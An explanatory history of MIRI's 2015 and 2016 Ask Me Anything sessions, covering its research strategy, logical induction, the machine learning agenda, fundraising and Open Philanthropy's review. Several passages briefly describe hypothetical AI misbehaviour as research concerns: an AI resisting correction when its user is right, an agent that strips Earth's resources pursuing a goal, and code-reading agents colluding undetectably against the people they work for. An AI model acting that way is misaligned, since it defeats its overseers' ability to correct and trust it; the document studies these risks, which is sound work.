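# MIRI's Ask Me Anything sessions on the Effective Altruism Forum, 2015 and 2016

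## The two sessions and the institute that held them

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of AI systems more capable than people. On 11 June 2015 and 12 October 2016, it took questions from the public on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to work out where their money and working hours will do the most good. Both sessions were "Ask Me Anything" threads, or AMAs, in which a guest announces a time, readers post whatever questions they like, and the guest answers in the same thread. Nate Soares, who had just become MIRI's executive director, led the first session, and four colleagues joined him for the second. The two threads record how MIRI justified its existence in the mid-2010s to readers who had money to donate and many other causes to choose from.

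### What MIRI was worried about

Nearly every answer relies on two terms. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means an AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that humans do, unlike a program that only plays chess or filters spam. AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what their designers or users intend. MIRI's staff used to call this "Friendly AI". In *I am Nate Soares, AMA!*, Soares (2015) wrote that they asked Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, for his thoughts on terminology before settling on "AI alignment". Soares remembered the term as Russell's suggestion.

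The worry does not depend on a machine that hates anyone, or even on one that is conscious. A MIRI reply in Soares's thread starts from Deep Blue, the chess computer, which steers the pieces on a board toward a winning position. A "full" AI would steer objects in the world at large toward some goal, and it might have goals only in the limited sense in which Deep Blue has them. Another reply supplies the danger: such a system could make very clever long-term plans to produce as much diamond as possible, or to compute digits of pi, and strip the Earth of resources along the way. Respect for truth or beauty, or for other living things, does not come free with the ability to plan. Someone has to work out how to put it there. (If the machine did turn out to need consciousness, MIRI thought its task would get harder, since the designers would then owe something to the machine as well.)

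Readers in both sessions also asked whose intentions should count. In 2016 one asked whose values a friendly AGI should learn, given that humanity includes ISIS. Rob Bensinger, answering for MIRI (2016) in *Ask MIRI Anything (AMA)*, said the more modest immediate aim was to make it technically possible to align an AGI with its operators' interests at all, and to keep early systems away from hard moral questions. He thought Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" was a plausible target for the very long run. Under that proposal, an AI would act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and understood themselves better. Bensinger would have counted every sentient being, including animals. In Soares's thread a year earlier, he had described a nearer-term trade-off, that an AI that resists misuse when its user is wrong may also resist correction when the user is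 right.

### From outreach to mathematics

Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The founders wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as they could. They assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality, according to a later MIRI history by Malo Bourgon, who became its chief executive in 2023. When Yudkowsky first looked into the problem properly, he decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. From about 2006 to 2012, the staff spent most of their effort building communities around existential risk (human extinction or something comparably final) and around reasoning well. They also ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit.

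The change of direction that led to the two sessions came in 2013. Singularity University, a separate organisation, had acquired the Summit in December 2012, and the institute agreed to change its name to avoid confusion between the two brands. MIRI (2013) announced the new name in January. A new organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality, took over the training in reasoning. In April, after some months of planning with more than 20 outside advisers, MIRI (2013) explained in *MIRI's Strategy for 2013* that it would cut back on public outreach and focus its research on mathematics.

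MIRI reasoned that more outreach might not achieve much, and that Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and a new centre at Cambridge had started doing the same work with a prestige that MIRI could not match.

MIRI had several reasons for choosing mathematics. It classed an open problem in Friendly AI as a mathematics problem if someone could state it precisely, and as a philosophy problem otherwise. How to extrapolate human values was still a philosophy problem. MIRI hoped to turn philosophy problems into mathematics problems over time. Good philosophical and strategic work was hard to buy, because few people could do it and much of the earlier thinking existed only in conversation. A mathematician could work on a well-stated problem without sharing any of MIRI's views about AI. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers read and commented on one draft result within hours of MIRI posting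 it on its blog. MIRI could also test the approach cheaply, since a small workshop cost about $5,000. The first, held in November 2012 with four participants, had already produced a new probabilistic logic. MIRI said it might or might not hire mathematicians in 2013.

These reasons are practical ones. They concern what MIRI could afford and what academics would take up, more than whether mathematics would make an AI safe. Yudkowsky put the underlying attitude more bluntly that October, in Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013): civilisation did not seem to be handling the problem, so "our mission: just go do it." (The Open Philanthropy Project, or Open Phil, is a large funder of AI safety work that now goes by the name Coefficient Giving.)

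By its own account, MIRI got results quickly. Its *2013 in Review* counts about as much public Friendly AI research in 2013 as in all earlier years combined, though Yudkowsky judged what qualified and there had been little such research before. *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) kept the same strategy and left most outreach to FHI, the Cambridge centre, Russell and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a newer group that funds work on large-scale risks.

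In the second AMA, a reader asked how the shift had gone. Bensinger, answering for MIRI, said the research half had gone well, with two researchers added in 2014 and four in 2015. He said MIRI was probably doing more outreach than before in absolute terms, but that outreach was a shrinking share of its work. He roughly estimated that staff did six hours of research for every hour of outreach. They now spent their outreach time talking with AI research groups about possible collaborations, whereas before they had tried to spread ideas among "various intellectuals and futurists".

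### Why the Effective Altruism Forum

Effective altruists compare charities by expected impact, which is roughly the good a donation would do if the work succeeds, multiplied by the chance that it does. By that measure, a handful of mathematicians can compete with a malaria charity if the disaster they hope to prevent is large enough and few other people are working on it. In 2015 MIRI could not count lives saved and had little to show a donor besides this argument.

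Some readers thought the argument persuaded people too easily. Diego Caleiro, one of the questioners in 2015, wrote that new effective altruists went from caring about impact to caring about existential risk, then to AI, then straight to donating to MIRI, and that the last step "frequently involves very little thought". His comment appears in *Nate Soares is answering questions about MIRI at the EA Forum*, a digest of the session posted on LessWrong, a related forum about reasoning and AI.

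MIRI chose this audience deliberately. When someone asked in 2016 why the session was not on Reddit, where it would have reached far more people, Bensinger replied for MIRI that effective altruists already shared much of its background knowledge, priorities and style of thinking. A Reddit session would have had to stick to the basics, and he thought FHI or Russell's new centre at Berkeley would be better suited to that. MIRI could therefore give more detailed answers on the Forum, but those answers often skip the premises an outsider would most want to dispute.

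### June 2015: a new director

Luke Muehlhauser, executive director since 2011, announced on 6 May 2015 that he was leaving for GiveWell, a charity evaluator that many effective altruists follow. In the announcement, *A fond farewell and a new Executive Director* (Muehlhauser, 2015), he named Soares as his successor, with the unanimous support of the board. Soares writes in *Introductions* that he was still working at Google when he attended his first MIRI workshop in December 2013, and that a job offer followed soon after. In a little over a year as a research fellow, he wrote a dozen papers, half of them as primary author. Six of the papers went into the technical agenda, which set out MIRI's open problems.

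He took over on Monday 1 June, as *June 2015 Newsletter* (Muehlhauser, 2015) confirms. The AMA followed on Thursday 11 June, from 15:00 to 18:00 US Pacific time. The thread opened the day before so that questions could accumulate, and they did. Ryan Carey, who thanked Soares at the end, counted over 30 answers, or about one every six minutes. Some were very short. Soares wrote "Not great" when asked for the probability that humanity or a good successor species would survive the next thousand years, and gave the same answer when asked for the probability that MIRI would be first to build an AGI that out-programs any human. Other answers were as long as a short essay. Bensinger helped with a few, and many questions got no reply, including one about the economist Robin Hanson's case against very rapid self-improvement by AI.

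MIRI's research team had three people, and a fourth, Jessica Taylor, was due in August. Soares expected his biggest change to be more engagement with mainstream academia, although he thought Muehlhauser would probably have pushed the same way. He acknowledged that the old Singularity Institute had made "some obvious mistakes" and pointed readers to a 2012 critique by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell. Muehlhauser had tried to teach him, among other things, to attack the biggest constraint first, and to rely less on his own explicit models and more on advice from people who had already done something similar. Soares said it remained to be seen whether he had really learned these lessons.

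No fundraiser was running on the day of the first session, so it served mainly to introduce the new director, though several readers asked about money. The summer fundraiser opened about five weeks later, on 17 July.

### What changed before the second session

By June 2015, two events had done much to make AI risk a respectable topic. In the summer of 2014, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book on the risks of smarter-than-human AI. In January 2015, FLI held a conference in Puerto Rico that produced an open letter calling for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial". According to *MIRI's 2015 Summer Fundraiser!* (MIRI, 2015), FLI then began distributing $10 million in grants to dozens of research groups, including MIRI. It was unclear whether the interest would last. In the first AMA, Soares said his guesses about the next five years ranged from "well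 that was a nice fad while it lasted" to billions of dollars flowing into the field.

OpenAI was the most conspicuous newcomer to the field. Its founders announced it in December 2015 as a nonprofit AI laboratory with a declared interest in safety. In 2016 researchers from OpenAI, Google Brain and Stanford published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a list of research problems aimed at machine learning engineers. That same year, Russell launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley with Open Phil's support. When a reader of the second AMA asked whom to follow in the field besides the people at MIRI, Bourgon named researchers at OpenAI, Google Brain, DeepMind, Stanford, Berkeley and Oxford.

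### October 2016: five people and a fundraiser

MIRI had grown along with the field. *MIRI's 2016 Fundraiser* (MIRI, 2016) counted seven technical research staff, with two more about to join. MIRI listed five likely participants for the second AMA, and all five answered questions. Soares was executive director and primary author of the "agent foundations" agenda, the older research programme on the mathematics of ideal reasoning. Taylor, by now a research fellow, was the primary author of the newer agenda on machine learning. Bourgon was chief operating officer, Bensinger managed research communications, and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen was a research associate.

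The session began at 10:00 Pacific time on Wednesday 12 October 2016. A LessWrong notice by MIRI (2016) misdates it as "Wednesday, Oct. 11", but MIRI's *October 2016 Newsletter* (2016) has the right date. There was no three-hour limit this time. The team checked in at 10:04 and signed off at 10:55 that night, promising a few more answers the next day.

MIRI opened the thread with three pieces of news from the 16 months since Soares's session. It had developed logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Half of the research team had started on the machine learning agenda. Open Phil had reviewed MIRI's work and given it $500,000.

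Fundraising was much more prominent in the 2016 session than in 2015. The session took place during a fundraiser that ran from 16 September to 31 October, with 19 days left, and MIRI said that part of the purpose was to answer questions about its plans and funding gap. The people answering questions were also asking for donations that month, which matters when reading their answers.

The questioners in the two threads included people deciding where to donate, software developers, an engineering student, a lawyer and a former MIRI intern who asked through a friend. Their questions included when AGI would arrive, whether MIRI's mathematics would matter when it did, how to get hired, whether Soares was single, what MIRI thought of OpenAI and whether animals counted morally.

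In a later exchange about Open Phil's criticisms of MIRI, Soares told another Forum member, Gregory Lewis, that he had been hoping for more questions along those lines in the AMA. The exchange appears in *All of So8res's Comments + Replies* (So8res is Soares's Forum handle).

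## Why MIRI put mathematical theory first

In 2013, MIRI's reasons for doing mathematics were mostly about cost and what academics would take up. In the 2015 AMA, Soares gave a reason about safety itself. He thought nobody knew how to build a machine that would reliably pursue any goal at all, even with every practical obstacle removed.

### The diamond machine

Soares described MIRI's approach as pretending to solve a much easier problem. The programmer has unlimited computing power and only has to build a machine that makes as much diamond as possible, rather than one that serves human values, which are hard to describe. Soares said he still could not write that program, and the approach is to work first on whatever a programmer can't do even under those conditions.

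The obvious starting point is AIXI, an equation by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter that defines an ideal agent. The agent weighs every computable explanation of what it has observed, favours the simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Soares thought AIXI was powerful enough to destroy the world, given a computer that could run it. But AIXI maximises a reward signal that arrives from outside, rather than diamonds. The equation also places the agent outside the world it is predicting, where nothing can damage or alter it.

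So the programmer might write the goal directly into the machine's model of the world. Suppose that model is made of atoms, and the programmer awards the machine one point per second for every carbon atom bonded to four other carbon atoms. Later the machine learns nuclear physics. Its new model contains protons, neutrons and electrons, and nothing in it is labeled "carbon". The programmer would like the machine to work out that the old carbon atoms are the new six-proton atoms, and perhaps to ask whether every isotope counts. But nothing in the scoring rule requires this. The machine could equally conclude that none of these objects is "true carbon" and search the whole universe for some. It would then have lost its original goal by learning better physics. MIRI calls this the ontology identification problem, and Soares admitted that its papers had so far treated it only shallowly.

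The diamond example is strong because it involves no ethics, so nobody can blame the failure on vague human values. Its weakness, which is easier to see now than in 2015, is that it assumes somebody writes the goal as a formula over the machine's model of the world. Developers train today's language models on text and feedback instead, and these models can easily explain the isotopes of carbon. That helps with what "diamond" refers to, but it leaves open whether a trained system will act on the meaning its developers intended.

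Soares's hope for the next five years was a "fully naturalized AIXI", a solid theory of how one would build an aligned AI by brute force with "ungodly amounts of computing power". "Naturalized" means that the agent is part of the world, as any real machine would be. He called five years "pretty wildly optimistic" and said progress on any one part would thrill him. In the second AMA he listed the parts as five open problems:

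- Reasoning well under logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about statements that logic already settles but that the reasoner has not had time to work out.
- Identifying the best available decision, given a model of the world and a goal. This means working out what would happen if the machine did things that it will not in fact do, and no good theory of that existed.
- Learning about an environment from inside it. AIXI's predictor is bigger than the world it predicts, while a real machine is a small piece of its world.
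- Finding what a goal refers to in a realistic model of the world, as in the carbon case.
- Reasoning about the behaviour of smarter reasoners. A machine that designs its own successor needs grounds to trust it without being able to predict its every move.

### Research without feedback

One reader in 2015 asked how MIRI would make its research relevant to future AI developers without concrete feedback. Another asked Soares to respond to "Why I'm Skeptical of Unproven Causes", an essay by the effective altruist Peter Hurford. Soares summarized Hurford as arguing that people rarely find actions that reliably change the future far in advance, especially when they have no hard measure of success.

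Soares replied with the example of Andrey Kolmogorov, who put probability theory on a formal footing in the 1930s. If a visitor had asked Kolmogorov how his theory would help people reason about chance in the future, he could only have said that he was still working out what "chance" meant. But he could still get feedback by checking whether a definition had the properties he wanted. MIRI got the same kind of feedback. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at FHI, had formally defined an agent meant to be indifferent between certain outcomes, and Benya Fallenstein of MIRI found a way to blackmail it. Soares thought a proof that an idea doesn't work was about as concrete as feedback gets.

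He also asked Hurford whether starting work on nuclear containment would have been a speculative cause in 1942, with the Manhattan Project well under way. Thousands of person-hours and billions of dollars a year, he wrote, were already going into making AI more capable. He agreed that people are bad at causing large social changes on purpose, but said they have a good record of producing mathematics, citing Alonzo Church and Alan Turing on computing and Claude Shannon on information. If any single team is unlikely to succeed, he added, donors should fund several.

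In the comments on the essay, Hurford wrote that "unproven" had been the wrong word, and that the real concern was whether a cause has tight feedback loops and takes an experimental approach. Another commenter replied that MIRI's work had tight feedback loops, because a proof either works or fails, but no experiments.

That seems about right. A proof can quickly show that a definition is broken, but it can't show that any AI people later build will resemble the thing defined, and Soares allowed that critics could fairly ask whether an aligned AI needs a theory of logical uncertainty. The Kolmogorov comparison is weakest here, because gamblers and insurers had used probability for centuries before him and he could check his axioms against their practice. The 1942 comparison supports AI safety as a subject more than MIRI's approach to it. Physicists in 1942 knew that their problem involved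 neutrons and uranium, whereas Soares told another reader that MIRI knew too little about what real AGI designs would look like to build parts for them. The measures he listed for how MIRI judged itself were mostly counts of papers, posts and people, and he described progress on the core problems as "a very fuzzy metric".

He described three ways the work could turn out not to matter. Someone else might produce the theory first, which he would count as a win. It might be possible to build a safe AGI without understanding why it is safe, though he didn't think this likely enough "to bet the universe on". Or the world might need the theory and MIRI might not finish it in time.

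### Logical induction, step by step

Fifteen months later MIRI had a result on the first of the five problems. Ordinary probability theory deals well with a coin that has landed out of sight but badly with the 87,653rd digit of pi, which arithmetic has already fixed. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) explain why in *Logical Induction*. If the sentence φ, "the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7", is true, then 1 + 1 = 2 implies φ in the logician's sense, because anything implies a true statement. By the laws of probability, if A implies B, then Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B). A perfect reasoner must therefore be at least as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2 before doing any calculation.

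By early 2016 MIRI had split the problem into two requirements (MIRI 2016). First, a good reasoner's probabilities should be consistent with known logical relations. If a program can't output both a 3 and a 7, for example, the probabilities of those two outputs should add up to at most 1. Second, the probabilities should reflect observed patterns. Someone who has seen enough digits of pi should come to expect as many 8s as 3s, although nobody has proved that the two are equally common. MIRI had an algorithm for each requirement, but the two seemed incompatible. Scott Garrabrant, a research fellow, was walking to work when he thought of a way to satisfy both requirements.

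His idea treats beliefs as prices in a stock market. A share in a mathematical sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A slow theorem-prover runs in the background and keeps adding to a list of settled sentences. Every day the reasoner posts prices, with 50 cents meaning a probability of 50%, and traders buy and sell at those prices. Each trader is a computer program that must be efficient, meaning that its running time on day n may grow no faster than some fixed power of n.

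On any given day, what the theorem-prover has settled is consistent with many ways of assigning true or false to the sentences, and each assignment gives the trader's holdings a value. A trader exploits the market if, over time, these possible values have no upper limit but never fall below some fixed level. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trader can exploit its prices.

Suppose no fast method can predict the nth digit of pi for very large n, and the reasoner keeps pricing sentences of the form "the nth digit of pi is a 7" at 30 cents. A trader can sell shares in these sentences one after another, pausing whenever too many bets are open so that its possible losses stay limited. As the theorem-prover works out the digits, about one sentence in ten turns out to be true. The trader collects 30 cents a share and pays out 10 on average, so its profit grows without limit. A logical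 inductor can't be exploited this way, so its prices must approach 10 cents. If a fast method does exist, some trader will use it, and the prices must approach $1 for the true sentences and $0 for the false ones.

The same kind of argument shows that prices eventually settle, since a trader could profit from endless swings by buying low and selling high. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter version of the paper, lists twelve properties that philosophers and mathematicians had wanted from such a reasoner. Garrabrant and colleagues designed for only two of them, that a computer can run the method and that efficient traders can't exploit it, and the other ten followed. They also proved that an algorithm meeting the condition exists. It combines the traders into one firm, limits what each can lose, and looks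 each day for prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing.

One of those properties matters for machines that change themselves. Such a machine has to rely on conclusions its later self will reach, but Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, answering for MIRI in 2016, explained that a system able to prove "if my future self proves A, then A is true" would be inconsistent. A logical inductor has a weaker belief, roughly that if its future self is confident in A, then A is probably true. It therefore trusts its own reasoning without having proved that reasoning sound, and nobody had to add this property by hand.

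Logical induction is useless in practice, as its inventors said. The algorithm uses computing resources wastefully, has no method for selecting which questions to work on, and is guaranteed to behave well only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is. In 2015, Soares had expected that a good theory of logical uncertainty would probably bring advanced AI sooner. He accepted this because he preferred ten years spent on solid foundations to twenty years made up of "19 years of hacks and 1 year of patches". According to Anna Salamon, a board member quoted in MIRI's *2018 update* (2018), the staff "tried paranoidly" to make sure logical induction wasn't dangerous before they released it. Their caution looks excessive for such an impractical algorithm.

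In the second AMA, Soares said logical induction was serious progress on two, maybe three, of the five problems and raised his confidence in MIRI's mathematical instincts. He said he would have lost confidence in the approach without results of this quality within five years. But he also said "it isn't that big a result" and that it was not a tool for aligning actual AI systems.

A reader asked for specific predictions of how the logical induction paper would be received. MIRI gave a 70% chance that, among machine learning researchers who find AIXI useful and who spend a couple of hours on logical induction, at least 40% would think it at least a third as interesting or useful as AIXI. It guessed that about half of mathematicians interested in both Bayesian reasoning and Gödel's incompleteness theorem would find it quite interesting. It is good that MIRI gave numbers, but both forecasts concern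 people already inclined to like this kind of work, and MIRI expected researchers outside that group to be unmoved.

### The machine learning agenda

Taylor's agenda, "Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems", was closer to existing technology. She explained in the second AMA that it grew out of asking what MIRI would work on if it knew that the technology for AGI would exist in about 20 years and would resemble deep learning. The written agenda never states this hypothetical. Much of the agenda therefore concerns AI that carries out limited tasks and need not improve itself. A typical question was how to use an extremely powerful learning system safely without knowing how it works inside. In its strategy update that August, MIRI (2016) said the programme would focus on error tolerance (keeping a system correctable when its designers have made mistakes) and on specifying values.

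One reader asked why MIRI, which claimed to do the research that others would neglect, was moving into machine learning, where everybody else was. Taylor answered that the particular problems on the agenda were still quite neglected, though she conceded that others might get to some of them later. She argued that if AGI came soon there would be less safety research in total, so work for that case was more valuable, and that good early papers would give newcomers something to build on. She also said she would find it hard to think about alignment without thinking about how to train learning systems to behave well using feedback. Training on human feedback later became a standard way to shape the behaviour of language models.

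### Proof and values

MIRI did not aim to prove an AI friendly, though readers often assumed it did because its work involved so much logic. In reply to a joke question about proving AIs friendly, Benson-Tilsen said that the main difficulty was working out what properties a safe system should have, more than verifying them. Soares told another reader that he doubted AGI developers would ever prove anything substantial about how well a system would work in practice, though he expected decent statistical guarantees. The confusion is understandable, because MIRI did study hypothetical machines that prove theorems as part of their reasoning.

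The staff mostly wanted to postpone the question of whose values a system should serve, as Bensinger's reply about ISIS showed. He also gave a practical reason for eventually counting everyone, which was that if designers exclude one group, others will fear they are next, and people will fight over who gets a say. Soares had no working definition of what is valuable and did not want programmers to write one in by hand. When a lawyer suggested using the body of law as a guide, MIRI replied that it would make useful training data, but that getting a machine to follow the law's intent and not merely its letter was still unsolved.

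### What became of the research

The machine learning agenda lasted about a year. *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) grades MIRI's public research on a scale from 1 (limited progress) to 5 (sizable progress), alongside MIRI's earlier predictions. Most of the machine learning work falls under error tolerance and value specification.

| Research area | 2015 predicted | 2015 result | 2016 predicted | 2016 result |
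|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and learning from inside an environment | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Decision theory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Reasoning about smarter reasoners | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Error tolerance | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Value specification | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

MIRI rated its own work, so the absolute numbers mean little, but the pattern is informative. MIRI did as well as or better than it expected on abstract reasoning, and in 2016 it fell short on both areas closest to controlling an actual system. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) reports that it had cut back the machine learning agenda because the work seemed "less obviously tractable", and that the researchers on it had left on good terms for other projects.

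In the same 2017 strategy update, MIRI's staff said they now thought AGI was more likely to arrive before 2035 than they had thought a year or two earlier, and more likely to resemble present-day machine learning. This was close to Taylor's hypothetical. Yet the research MIRI began that year looked for entirely new foundations for AI that would be transparent from the start, as an alternative to gradient descent, the method of small repeated corrections by which developers train neural networks. In December MIRI (2017) said it hoped to hire about ten people over two years, mostly software engineers. The engineers wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language popular with mathematicians, and MIRI kept the results private by default in case publishing them sped up AI development.

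In the 2018 update, Soares described the purpose as "deconfusion", which meant becoming able to "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". He gave the example of infinity, which confused the best mathematicians of 1700 but doesn't confuse a good student today. By that standard, logical induction was a success even though nobody could use it. But outsiders can hardly check whether a private research group has become less confused. In 2015 Soares had answered the complaint about feedback by pointing to theorems, which anyone can read, but for much of the new work outsiders had only MIRI's own judgement to rely on.

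In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He was unsure whether to blame the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. Part of the reason was that they were moving too slowly for how soon AGI might arrive. In 2015, Soares had named a theory that does not arrive in time as one possible outcome, but in 2018 nobody involved had expected the research to end soon. MIRI deserves credit for stating this judgement plainly in a year when it spent about $7.4 million.

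The older agent foundations work continued alongside it. Garrabrant and his colleague Abram Demski reorganised that work around "embedded agency", the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about. In 2024 MIRI made policy and public communication its priority. Harlan Stewart, who writes MIRI's newsletter, said then that MIRI was still supporting various technical research programmes, but the agent foundations team left the same year.

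Theorists elsewhere have kept using the mathematics. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) calls Garrabrant's method the "crown jewel" of the literature on logical uncertainty and borrows from it for prediction markets on questions that no event will settle. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) takes a different approach to learning from inside an environment, using a predictor whose forecasts depend on an oracle that must in turn forecast the predictor.

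The most direct use so far concerns AI agents that can read each other's code. A simple agent of this kind cooperates only if it can prove, within a set limit, that the other will cooperate. When it meets a copy of itself, the claim it is trying to prove is true only if its own search for a proof succeeds. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) resolves this circularity with a theorem by Andrew Critch that MIRI had listed among its 2015 results. But a proof doesn't allow for degrees of confidence, and *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, offers logical induction as a way for such agents to have partial confidence in each other before the proofs are finished. It also warns that agents that can read each other's code might collude against the people they work for, in ways those people could not detect.

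## Whether the research deserved donors' money

Donors in 2015 and 2016 had to decide without knowing how any of this research would turn out. In the first AMA, Soares said that MIRI was limited more by talent than by money at the time. He thought it quite plausible that MIRI would hire a handful of researchers before the end of the year, which would make its runway (how long it could operate on the money it had) start to look short. He expected money to be the constraint again by then.

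One reader suggested that small donations mattered less now that Elon Musk had put money into the field. Soares disagreed, writing that just ten people giving at the level of a few donors he named would together contribute as much each year as the Thiel Foundation. He also mentioned that MIRI had sent a number of donors to FHI the previous year, when FHI had a much larger funding gap.

### What the money was for

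The summer fundraiser that followed had five targets, and *2015 MIRI Summer Fundraiser* (Soares, 2015) tied each to a different plan. With $250,000, MIRI could keep a twelve-month runway and add one to three researchers. With $500,000, it could grow to ten core researchers. With $1.5 million, it could pay someone to recruit top mathematicians, and with $3 million, it could start to lengthen the runway. With $6 million, it would build a second research team with a different approach to the problem. MIRI raised $631,957 from 263 donors in its biggest fundraiser up to then, passing the first two targets.

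By October 2016, MIRI aimed to expand its technical research staff from seven to between 13 and 17. A staff of that size would cost $3–4 million a year, and MIRI said it would probably stop trying to grow once it reached that size and had two years' money in reserve. Its budget had risen from $950,000 in 2014 to about $1.75 million in 2016, and it expected to spend $2–2.2 million in 2017. The fundraiser had a basic target of $750,000, a "growth" target of $1 million and a "stretch" target of $1.25 million.

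These targets follow from the budget and the runway. MIRI entered the fundraiser with about 14 months' runway, or roughly $2.45 million at $2.1 million a year. A year of spending would leave $350,000. MIRI expected four-fifths of its donations to arrive during the fundraiser, so raising $750,000 then implied about $940,000 over the whole year. It also expected $580,000 in grants, mostly from Open Phil. It would therefore reach the following autumn with a little under $1.9 million, or between ten and eleven months' runway. The same calculation gives just over twelve months for the $1 million growth target and about fourteen for the $1.25 million stretch target. This fits MIRI's statement that $1 million left some risk of dropping below a year's runway and $1.25 million left no real risk.

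MIRI could already operate for more than a year, so a donor in 2016 was paying for growth. The fundraiser brought in $589,248 from 251 donors, about $160,000 short of the basic target. Donations in November and December made up the difference.

### How MIRI judged itself

A reader in 2015 asked how MIRI measured its own success. Most of the counts Soares listed, such as conferences attended, workshop participants and the size of the research team, go up when a research group gets more money, whether or not its ideas are any good. Papers in prestigious journals and technical results by people MIRI did not employ are more useful measures because they depend on outsiders.

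In the second AMA, someone asked what would make the staff give up on MIRI. One staff member said MIRI produced research that universities and companies would not produce by default, helped steer them toward alignment, and contributed knowledge of how to reduce the risk. This person would give up if the research were weak and the steering were no stronger than it was then. They would probably also do something different if steering looked too hard, the research was going too slowly, and game-changing AI seemed close. Another would lose confidence in MIRI if academia and industry were going to do the neglected work anyway, and might leave if MIRI's research path was doomed and its skills weren't worth redirecting.

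These conditions are sensible, but a donor couldn't have checked most of them from outside. MIRI later came close to meeting the one about speed, when it gave up its main project in 2020 partly because the work was too slow.

Another reader asked how a layman with college-level mathematics should evaluate the work. MIRI replied that there was no simple test and listed indirect evidence for and against it. Russell's group at Berkeley shared some of MIRI's interests, a top AI conference had accepted one of MIRI's papers, and the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson thought logical induction was important. But Open Phil's advisers doubted that logical uncertainty or decision theory would matter for safety, and no leading decision theorist had given MIRI's work on decisions a significant public endorsement. The list was candid for an organisation in the middle of a fundraiser. Most donors still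 had to rely on other people's opinions, and Open Phil had done the most thorough review.

### Open Phil's review

In September 2016 Open Philanthropy published its reasons for giving MIRI $500,000 "despite our strong reservations about MIRI's research". MIRI had picked five results from the previous 18 months. Open Philanthropy had asked it to favor work by newer staff, to learn what an additional hire would be likely to produce. Four of the results were about logical uncertainty, and the other was about how a system can reason about computations like its own.

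Open Phil had four technical advisers: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. All four co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", and Olah and Amodei later co-founded Anthropic. Two advisers and one or two outside reviewers read each of the four papers. The eight outside reviewers were seven computer science professors and a graduate student. MIRI had not yet written up the fifth result, logical induction, and wanted it kept confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, Open Phil's programme officer for AI risk, assessed it, after a presentation. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda and whether it would make AI safer. The advisers and Open Phil's staff then met for a day to compare impressions.

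They concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress on agent foundations and that the agenda had little potential to reduce the risk compared with other research Open Phil might fund. Open Phil held the second conclusion more tentatively. There was a strong consensus, though, that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI (AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution) within 20 years.

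The reviewers mostly found the work nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Phil's summary was that an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce about as much in one to three years, and that a student with a supervisor would be substantially faster. The comparison covers only the sample under review, but MIRI's 2015 spending of $1.65 million would have funded many graduate students.

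The individual reviews in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) are more varied than that summary. "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL", by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, concerns software that can reason about a program that checks proofs about programs that check proofs, and so on to any chosen depth. Its outside reviewer admired it and guessed that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. One of Open Phil's advisers thought it looked like the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but was "really unexcited about this as safety research". This adviser expected future AI to rely mostly on rules of thumb and to use formal logic only where it was useful.

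"Inductive Coherence", one of the papers that led to logical induction, did worse. One professor pointed out that its algorithm takes doubly exponential time, and suspected that nobody could tell how close its answer was to the right one after a limited run. The professor also wrote of MIRI's researchers, "These are smart guys, but they have no real computer science sensibilities", but admitted to not having read the papers carefully. An adviser objected that the paper was about what a system does eventually, when what matters is whether a particular system behaves reasonably now. The adviser's example of better research was a fix for Q-learning, a popular training method that makes systems overestimate how good their situation is.

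### Why $500,000

Open Phil had considered a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. It decided against this mainly because it had doubts about the agent foundations work. It thought a case could be made for any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and gave several reasons for choosing one in between.

Open Phil thought its own judgement might be wrong. Few people were qualified to assess the research, and Christiano, who had thought about these topics longer than the other advisers, tended to be the most optimistic about it. If MIRI was right, supporting it would be very valuable, because traditional funders were unlikely to do so. Open Phil also wanted more people, and a greater variety of them, working on AI safety, and it thought the new machine learning agenda might turn out better than the old one. It gave MIRI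 some credit for writing in depth about the alignment problem as early as 2001, when very few others were. Part of the money was meant to recognise the time that MIRI's senior staff had put into the review.

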